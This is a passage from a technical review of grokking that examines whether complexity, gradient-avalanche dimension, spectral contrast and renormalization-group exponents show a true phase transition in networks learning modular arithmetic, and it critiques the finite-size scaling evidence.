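The experiments used transformers trained on four operations modulo 113, with one layer for addition and multiplication and two for subtraction and division. The training sets contained 20% or 30% of each operation's table. With regularization, complexity rose while the network memorized, peaked, and fell as it generalized. Without regularization, the networks tended to stay complex and never generalized. Complexity therefore differs between the memorizing and generalizing states, which makes it a better candidate than synergy.

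The measured shape still depends on the method. With rounding alone, DeMoss and colleagues could not see the rise and fall in the networks that learned addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. Their main plots use a generous allowance, $\epsilon = 1$, under which a network that was almost certain of its training answers could give them a typical probability of only 37% after simplification. But the rise and fall did appear at other values of $\epsilon$.

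They also tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices. If $\bar\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a matrix, scaled to add up to 1, its effective rank is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i\Big),$$

so ten equal singular values give 10 and a single dominant one gives about 1. The effective rank also fell as networks generalized. In some of the networks this was partly by design, because a new regularizer penalized it directly.

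DeMoss and colleagues call the fall in complexity a "sharp phase transition". Their main curves average six seeds, so we can't tell whether complexity jumps in any single run. They also used only one model size per task, so we can't tell whether the fall becomes steeper in larger models.

### The dimension of gradient avalanches

Two papers by Ping Wang do compare sizes. The method treats a network's gradient as if it were stress in an earthquake model. It places all $N$ parameters on a random graph that has nothing to do with the network's own connections. Every parameter whose gradient is among the largest tenth gives away 30% of it, divided equally among its neighbours. If this pushes a neighbour over the threshold, that neighbour passes on part of its own gradient, and so on for at most 20 rounds. The total number of these transfers is the size of the avalanche. Repeating the measurement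 in networks of several sizes gives the dimension $D$ through

$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest avalanche in an epoch.

Random, unrelated gradients give $D \approx 1$ because a tenth of the parameters always start the avalanche, which makes its size grow roughly in proportion to $N$. A different $D$ means the number of transfers per parameter depends on network size.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) trained eight networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters on XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. $D$ averaged 0.90 before the rise in accuracy and 1.20 after it. At 0.90, the largest network has about 27% fewer transfers per parameter than the smallest, and at 1.20 it has about 90% more. The networks trained on all four possible inputs, so the rise in accuracy was abrupt learning, not delayed generalization.

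*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) repeated the measurement on a genuine grokking task. Transformers of six widths, with about 6,600 to 115,000 parameters, learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the addition table. This time $D$ fell from an average of 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after. A control that left the training updates unchanged gave a similar curve, so the measurement did not cause the change.

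Wang interprets the opposite directions as evidence that both systems are drawn to a critical state at $D = 1$. But the method also gives 1 for unstructured gradients, and a quantity that moves from one side of 1 to the other has to pass through it. A value such as 1.1 also doesn't identify a phase, because it is on the memorizing side for addition and on the learned side for XOR.

$D$ crossed 1 a little earlier than the description "precisely at the generalization transition" suggests. Wang dates grokking to the first epoch with more than 99% test accuracy, and at about that point $D$ was already 0.89 for addition modulo 59 and 0.91 for addition modulo 47. $D$ also differed between networks that grokked and networks that did not 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. At epoch 100, it was about 1.02 in the networks that grokked and 1.75 in those that did not, though the latter included a different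 range of widths, which could account for some of the gap.

Wang calls the change a phase transition, even though the XOR paper describes $D$ as evolving continuously. We can't tell from the data whether $D$ jumps or changes smoothly, because the XOR networks learned at different times, between epochs 12 and 134, and each value of $D$ is a fit across all eight network sizes at one epoch. Even if every network switched instantly, $D$ would change gradually as one size after another switched. In the transformers, combining runs that grokked at different times hid the crossing completely until Wang measured time relative to each run's own grokking epoch.

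Comparing averages before and after the transition also does not show whether $D$ jumps or changes smoothly. If $D$ rose in a straight line from 0.75 to 1.35, its averages over the two halves would be 0.90 and 1.20, the same as the values for XOR. The small error bars show that the two averages differ, but $D$ could still have passed gradually through the values between them.

A more basic problem is that no single network has a $D$, because $D$ describes how avalanches grow with network size. It therefore can't be tracked through a single run to look for a jump, and comparing its sharpness in small and large networks would require dividing the sizes into separate groups. The XOR paper also reports a measure defined for each network, the concentration of the weights in a few parameters. This rose by about 25% around the transition and fell back within about 50 epochs, so, like synergy, it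 marks the transition but does not distinguish the states before and after it.

### Comparing the measures

The table lists these measures alongside those from earlier experiments: weight norms (Liu et al.), restricted and excluded losses (Nanda et al.), LLC (Cullen et al.), spectral contrast (Bi et al.), and overlap (Rubin et al.).

| Measure | What it describes | Timing relative to test accuracy | Jump or smooth change | Sharpness compared across sizes |
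|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Overall size of the weights | Falls before and during the rise | Smooth | No |
| Restricted loss | Performance of the general circuit alone | Starts to fall well before | Smooth | No |
| Excluded loss | Training loss without the key frequencies | Rises before, then levels off | Smooth | No |
| LLC | Complexity of the solution | Peaks before, falls during | Smooth average over 100 runs | No |
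| Synergy | Information that neurons carry only jointly | Rises before, falls during | Fast, but no jump shown | No, 250 neurons only |
| Description length | Compressed size of the weights | Peaks at memorization, falls during | Steep, but no jump shown | No, one size per task |
| Avalanche dimension | Growth of gradient avalanches with network size | Crosses 1 shortly before 99% accuracy | Reported as continuous | No, each value combines six or eight sizes |
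| Spectral head–tail contrast | Concentration of hidden activity in a few directions | Measured only after training settles | Steep in the training share, jump unresolved | Yes, $p$ from 53 to 397 |
| Overlap of one neuron | Alignment with the teacher | Measured near equilibrium | Separate values for single neurons | Yes, $d$ from 53 to 212 |

The weight norm is a poor order parameter despite its prominence. It falls in some grokking networks and rises in others, and Bi and colleagues object that it mixes signs of a transition with effects of the optimizer and regularization. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* treats it as a control parameter. The restricted and excluded losses track the mechanism more directly, but computing them requires knowing which waves the network uses, so they are hard to apply to other tasks.

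Most rows come from different networks, so two rows might differ only because the experiments did. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) avoids this problem by following two measures in one network that learned addition modulo 53. The LLC rose early and then decayed smoothly. The number of features in the network's activity, estimated with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, dropped sharply when the network generalized. The two measures still had a correlation of 0.91.

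Other measures of the network's activity give similarly mixed results. *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022) found that the dimension of the last layer's activity dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. *Less is More* (2025) measured a local version of dimension on the training data. This dimension first increased in every run and later dropped only in the runs that grokked. Networks trained on 10% or 15% of the data didn't generalize, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise.

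*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, in networks learning arithmetic modulo 97, curvature across the path of training grew 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. This lead time grew as the 1.27th power of the time to grok, so it was about 19 times as long in a network that took ten times as long to grok.

One measure can jump while another changes smoothly in the same process. In Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, single neurons jump while the network's error falls gradually. A count of features can also jump while the features themselves change smoothly. If 50 unneeded features fade together at a steady rate, their total strength declines smoothly, but the number of features above some cutoff stays constant and then drops by 50 at once. A sudden drop in dimension therefore does not prove that the network crossed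 between two states.

Of the measures in the table, only the overlap of single neurons has shown both separate values and a change that sharpens with network size. But the networks in which this was measured were near equilibrium and did not show the delay seen in grokking. To look for the same jump during grokking, researchers would have to record individual neurons at closely spaced training steps in networks of several sizes.

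## Finite-size tests on modular addition

Unlike a crossover, a phase transition keeps sharpening as the system grows. Bi and colleagues used finite-size scaling to test which of the two occurs in transformers learning modular addition. They found evidence for a transition but could not tell whether it is first-order or continuous.

### Susceptibility and the Binder cumulant

Suppose a system of length $L$ in $d$ dimensions has $N = L^d$ parts, and researchers measure its order parameter $m$ many times at each setting of the control parameter. The susceptibility

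$$\chi = N\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle m\rangle^2\right)$$

measures how widely $m$ fluctuates. The factor $N$ offsets the fact that an average over more parts normally varies less. The Binder cumulant

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

describes the shape of the distribution. In a magnet, where $m$ is as likely to be negative as positive, $U_4$ is 0 for a bell curve around zero and 2/3 if $m$ takes only two opposite values. At a continuous transition the distribution has the same shape at every size, so the curves of $U_4$ for different sizes cross at one point.

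A first-order transition makes $U_4$ strongly negative. In the six-power landscape near $r = 1$, a small share of the probability may be at $m = \pm 1$ while the rest is near zero. The large values raise $\langle m^4\rangle$ far more than $\langle m^2\rangle^2$, so $U_4$ drops to about $-N/6$, or −33 at $N = 200$.

| | First-order transition | Continuous transition | Smooth crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
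| Width of the change | shrinks as $1/N$ | shrinks as $L^{-1/\nu}$ | settles at a fixed value |
| Peak of $\chi$ | grows as $N$ | grows as $L^{\gamma/\nu}$ | settles at a fixed value |
| Binder cumulant | deepening negative minimum | curves cross at one point | no lasting common crossing |
| Distribution of $m$ at the transition | separate peaks | broad | one narrowing peak |

The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are the same for whole classes of systems, so physicists use them to identify which class a continuous transition belongs to.

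### Ten thousand runs on the addition table

Bi and colleagues use the modulus $p$ as the system size and the training fraction $f$ as the control parameter. They chose $p$ over width or parameter count as the measure of size because increasing $p$ enlarges the task without changing the model. Every run trained the same two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional internal vectors, using a weight decay of 1, batches of 512 equations and at most 40,000 steps.

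Their order parameter is the spectral head–tail contrast, or HTC. They feed held-out equations to the trained network, record its last hidden layer and find the directions in which this activity varies most. If $v_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th strongest direction, then

$$m = \log\frac{v_1+\dots+v_5}{v_6+\dots+v_{128}} .$$

The HTC is 0 when the five strongest directions hold half the variance and 4.6 when they hold 99%. Computing it does not require knowing which waves the network uses. Using the three strongest directions instead of five led to the same conclusion, while using the ten strongest weakened the contrast.

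The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training shares from 15% to 80%, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs on addition. A second sweep focused on the critical region, with six primes from 149 to 397 and training shares from 36% to 46% in one-point steps, for another 3,300 runs.

| Result | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Training share where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
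| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of power-law growth over saturation (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Two peaks across seeds | – | none found |

The HTC rose more steeply with $f$ at larger $p$, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size. Bi and colleagues take these results and the growth of the susceptibility peak as strong evidence against a smooth crossover. They leave the order of the transition unresolved because their evidence on it conflicts. The first sweep leaned toward a continuous transition. In the second, the two largest primes had negative Binder minima, which suggests a first-order transition, but the 50 seeds at each setting formed a single peak.

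The crossing point is less certain than its spread suggests. It moved by 0.028 between the sweeps, even though four of the primes appear in both. Subtraction and multiplication also showed crossings, at about 0.465 and 0.431, compared with 0.411 for addition in the original analysis. Multiplying nonzero numbers is equivalent to addition modulo $p-1$, so the thresholds for multiplication and addition should be close. The 0.02 gap between them is a rough guide to the error in such estimates, although the tasks are not identical, since $p-1$ is not prime and the multiplication table also contains zeros.

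### What a negative Binder minimum means here

The usual interpretation of $U_4$ assumes an order parameter symmetric around zero. The HTC was positive in these experiments, so Bi and colleagues use $U_4$ only to find crossings and, cautiously, as a sign of unusual fluctuations.

For a positive quantity, however, their two signs of a first-order transition cannot appear together. Suppose the seeds form two narrow groups, with the HTC of the upper group $r$ times that of the lower. If the groups are equally large, $U_4$ is always above 1/3. The lowest possible value,

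$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{(r^2+1)^2}{12\,r^2},$$

occurs when only a fraction $1/(r^2+1)$ of the seeds belong to the upper group. It is negative only if $r$ exceeds 3.15. Reaching −0.67 takes $r \approx 4.2$ and about 5% of the seeds, which is two or three out of 50. The test for two peaks requires a balanced number of seeds on either side of a gap, so it would miss them.

The negative minimum may therefore come from a handful of networks with unusually high HTC. These could be the first members of a second phase, or the few networks that generalized before training stopped. At a first-order transition, a slightly larger training share should produce two groups of similar size, unless the whole change happens between two neighbouring shares on the grid. Bi and colleagues found no such groups at any setting they examined. More seeds and a finer grid would make the test much stronger.

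The zero point of the HTC is also partly arbitrary. If all 128 directions had equal variance, the HTC would be $\log(5/123) = -3.2$, so it can be negative. Adding a constant to $m$ leaves the fluctuations unchanged but changes $U_4$, so the sign of $U_4$ is less meaningful here than for a magnet.

### The susceptibility comparison

To rule out a crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the peak susceptibility with a power law and with a curve proportional to $1 - e^{-bp}$, which levels off. Both fits have two adjustable parameters, and the power law's Akaike information criterion (AIC) was better by 11.4 on the first sweep and 16.8 on the second. If each prime supplies one data point, the power law's squared error was 2.4 times smaller than the other curve's on the first sweep and about 16 times smaller on the second, which had only six points.

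The levelling curve is easy to beat because it bends downward everywhere and so cannot fit faster-than-linear growth. A crossover whose peak grew slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off only beyond $p = 397$ would look like a power law in this range. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against a simple alternative, not against every possible crossover.

The definition of $\chi$ raises a more serious problem. The physical definition multiplies the variance by the system size, but they multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50. They argue that this prefactor does not affect whether the peak grows or levels off, which is true of a constant factor but not of one that grows with the system.

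Without the factor of $N$, the variance at a first-order transition with a fixed jump peaks at a quarter of the squared jump, however large the system is. A first-order transition would therefore produce the levelling-off that Bi and colleagues treat as the mark of a crossover. In a crossover the variance would shrink as $1/N$, and at a continuous transition it would normally shrink more slowly. If the variance keeps growing with $p$, the high and low values of the HTC are moving apart. This is possible because the HTC has no upper limit, but it is not the same as a diverging susceptibility.

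### A threshold or a deadline

Every run ended after at most 40,000 steps, so a long delay can be mistaken for a threshold. Gromov had already warned that long delays make the critical share hard to locate.

A deadline alone can produce a narrow boundary. Suppose the delay grows by 45% for each percentage point of data removed, as in Power and colleagues' permutation task, and the slowest seeds take twice as long as the fastest. The range between no networks finishing and all of them finishing would then span about two percentage points. The variance between seeds would peak inside that range, where some networks have generalized and others have not. To explain why the boundary sharpens with $p$, the delays would also have to vary less between seeds, or depend more steeply on data, in larger tables, and neither requires a transition in the final state.

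The limit is also stricter for large $p$. At a training share of 40%, the 40,000 steps cover the training set about 18,000 times when $p = 53$ but only 325 times when $p = 397$. A batch contains 46% of the training equations in the first case and less than 1% in the second, so the gradient noise also changes with $p$. The training process therefore varies with $p$ even when the architecture and optimizer are fixed.

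Other work suggests that the threshold should fall as $p$ rises, and Gromov found that it did in two-layer networks. *Why Do You Grok?* proves that about $p^{5/3}$ equations are enough for a suitably regularized network. As a share of the full table, that would halve between $p = 53$ and $p = 397$. Under Tian's bound the share would fall fivefold, and his experiments followed that trend. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 401 from 30% of the table without any delay. The largest modulus in the second sweep was almost the same, but that sweep's crossing was much higher, at 41.8%.

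These networks differ from Bi and colleagues' transformer, so the results do not directly contradict one another. But too little training on the larger tables could keep the crossing near 40% even as the true threshold falls. Bi and colleagues also found, at $p = 113$, that the boundary of the grokking region shifts with weight decay, whereas in Varma and colleagues' experiments, weight decay changed the delay but barely affected the critical dataset size. Repeating the second sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the crossing moves.

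### Seeds and neurons

In a physical system, $m$ fluctuates because heat moves the system among its states. Here the 50 values of $m$ come from 50 separate networks that differ in their initial weights and in the randomness of training. All 50 share one training set, so averaging over them does not remove the effect of which equations that set contains.

Their spread can therefore reflect chance differences from early in training that would disappear at equilibrium. For example, trained networks differ in how many frequencies they use, and each frequency normally occupies two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. If this carries over to the last hidden layer, a network with two equally strong frequencies would have almost all its variance in the first five directions, and so a high HTC. A network with five equally strong frequencies would spread its variance over ten directions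 and have an HTC near 0, even though both networks might answer every equation correctly.

The search for two groups of seeds also does not test the main prediction of Rubin and colleagues' mean-field theory, that specialized and unspecialized neurons coexist within each network in the mixed phase. All 50 networks could contain similar proportions of the two and so have similar HTC values. The distribution across seeds would then have one peak, as observed, even though the distribution across neurons had two. Testing this would require a histogram of individual neurons at each $p$, which the HTC cannot provide because it describes a whole layer.

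Bi and colleagues think a transition explains their results more easily than the kind of slow relaxation Zhang and colleagues propose. The time limit weakens that argument too, because a slowly relaxing network near the boundary would also appear to have stopped.

### A renormalization-group description

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the training epoch, rather than the amount of data, as the control parameter. They trained 30 two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97. All 30 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. They use the squared weight norm as the order parameter, weight decay as the analogue of a magnetic field, and the variance across runs as a proxy for the susceptibility.

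The renormalization group is a method for calculating critical exponents. One merges neighbouring parts of a system into blocks, works out how strongly the blocks interact, and repeats. Near a critical point, small departures from it grow by a fixed factor $\Lambda$ at each step. If each block contains two neighbours on a line, the corresponding exponent is $y = \log_2|\Lambda|$.

Hidden neurons have no neighbours, so Chen and colleagues construct some. They call two neurons strongly coupled if they respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights. They then arrange all 500 on a line so that strongly coupled neurons tend to be close together, and merge adjacent pairs. Two numbers summarize the couplings, the average strength between nearest neighbours and between second neighbours. A fit of how merging changes these numbers gives growth factors of 1.571 and −1.616, and standard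 formulas convert them into five exponents:

| Exponent | What it describes in the networks | Direct measurement | From merging neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | variance of the training loss before the transition | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| $\beta$ | change in the weight norm after it | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| $\gamma$ | variance of the weight norm after it | 0.480 | 0.438 |
| $\nu$ | spread of grokking times as $p$ grows | 1.400 | 1.444 |
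| $\delta$ | response of the norm to weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 |

The five values agree to within 10%, but this is weaker evidence than five independent matches would be, because the two growth factors are almost equal and a single number near 1.6 nearly determines the whole right-hand column. The fit that produced the growth factors used 65 network configurations, but nine of them have almost all the weight, and the central one alone has 64%. The table of exponents has no error bars.

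The direct measurements are also fragile. The fits for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ each use a separate stretch of training in which the distance from the transition changes only about threefold. Chen and colleagues place the transition at epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, but the variance of the norm peaks at epoch 118, and centring the fits there would give different exponents. The evidence that the line of neurons is a meaningful space is similarly weak. Coupling falls by about half across the range of distances, whereas a random order shows no decline. But the method picks the order that puts strong couplings close together, so some decline would appear even in a matrix without real geometry.

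The measurement of $\nu$ comes closest to a finite-size test. Across seven moduli and 350 runs, the relative spread in the epoch at which networks reached 50% test accuracy shrank as $p^{-0.71}$, and the accuracy curves lined up after rescaling. Averaging could have much the same effect without a critical point. If the timing depends on many independent contributions, its relative spread falls as $p^{-1/2}$ when their number grows with $p$ and as $p^{-1}$ when it grows with $p^2$, and the measured exponent lies between these two.

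Chen and colleagues assume the scaling of a continuous transition in their formulas, so they do not test whether the transition is first-order. They acknowledge that their runs are not an equilibrium ensemble, since each seed changes both the initial weights and the training set. They present the thermodynamic terms as an effective description.

### Three studies with three measures of size

Chen and colleagues cite two earlier finite-size studies, the one by Bi and colleagues and Wang's work on gradient avalanches in networks learning XOR.

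| | System size | What drives the change | Order of the transition | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | modulus $p$ | share of data | unresolved | $1/\nu$ between 0.5 and 3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | modulus $p$ | training epoch | assumed continuous | $1/\nu$ about 0.7 |
| Wang | number of parameters | training epoch | not tested | avalanche exponents only |

The two studies' values of $1/\nu$ overlap only because Bi and colleagues report such a wide range. Their estimate changed with the pair of primes they compared, and they decline to draw conclusions from it. The range includes 1 and 2, the values for a first-order transition if the number of parts grows as $p$ or as $p^2$. The studies also measure different widths, one in the share of data and the other in training time, and these need not shrink at the same rate.

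Neither of the other two studies reports exponents like Wang's. In the XOR networks, averaged over training, the largest avalanche grew as $N^{1.00}$ and the mean avalanche as $N^{1.15}$. A mean cannot exceed the maximum, so these two power laws cannot both hold as networks grow indefinitely. They describe small networks over too narrow a range of sizes to establish how very large ones behave. Wang leaves open which class of transitions the change belongs to.
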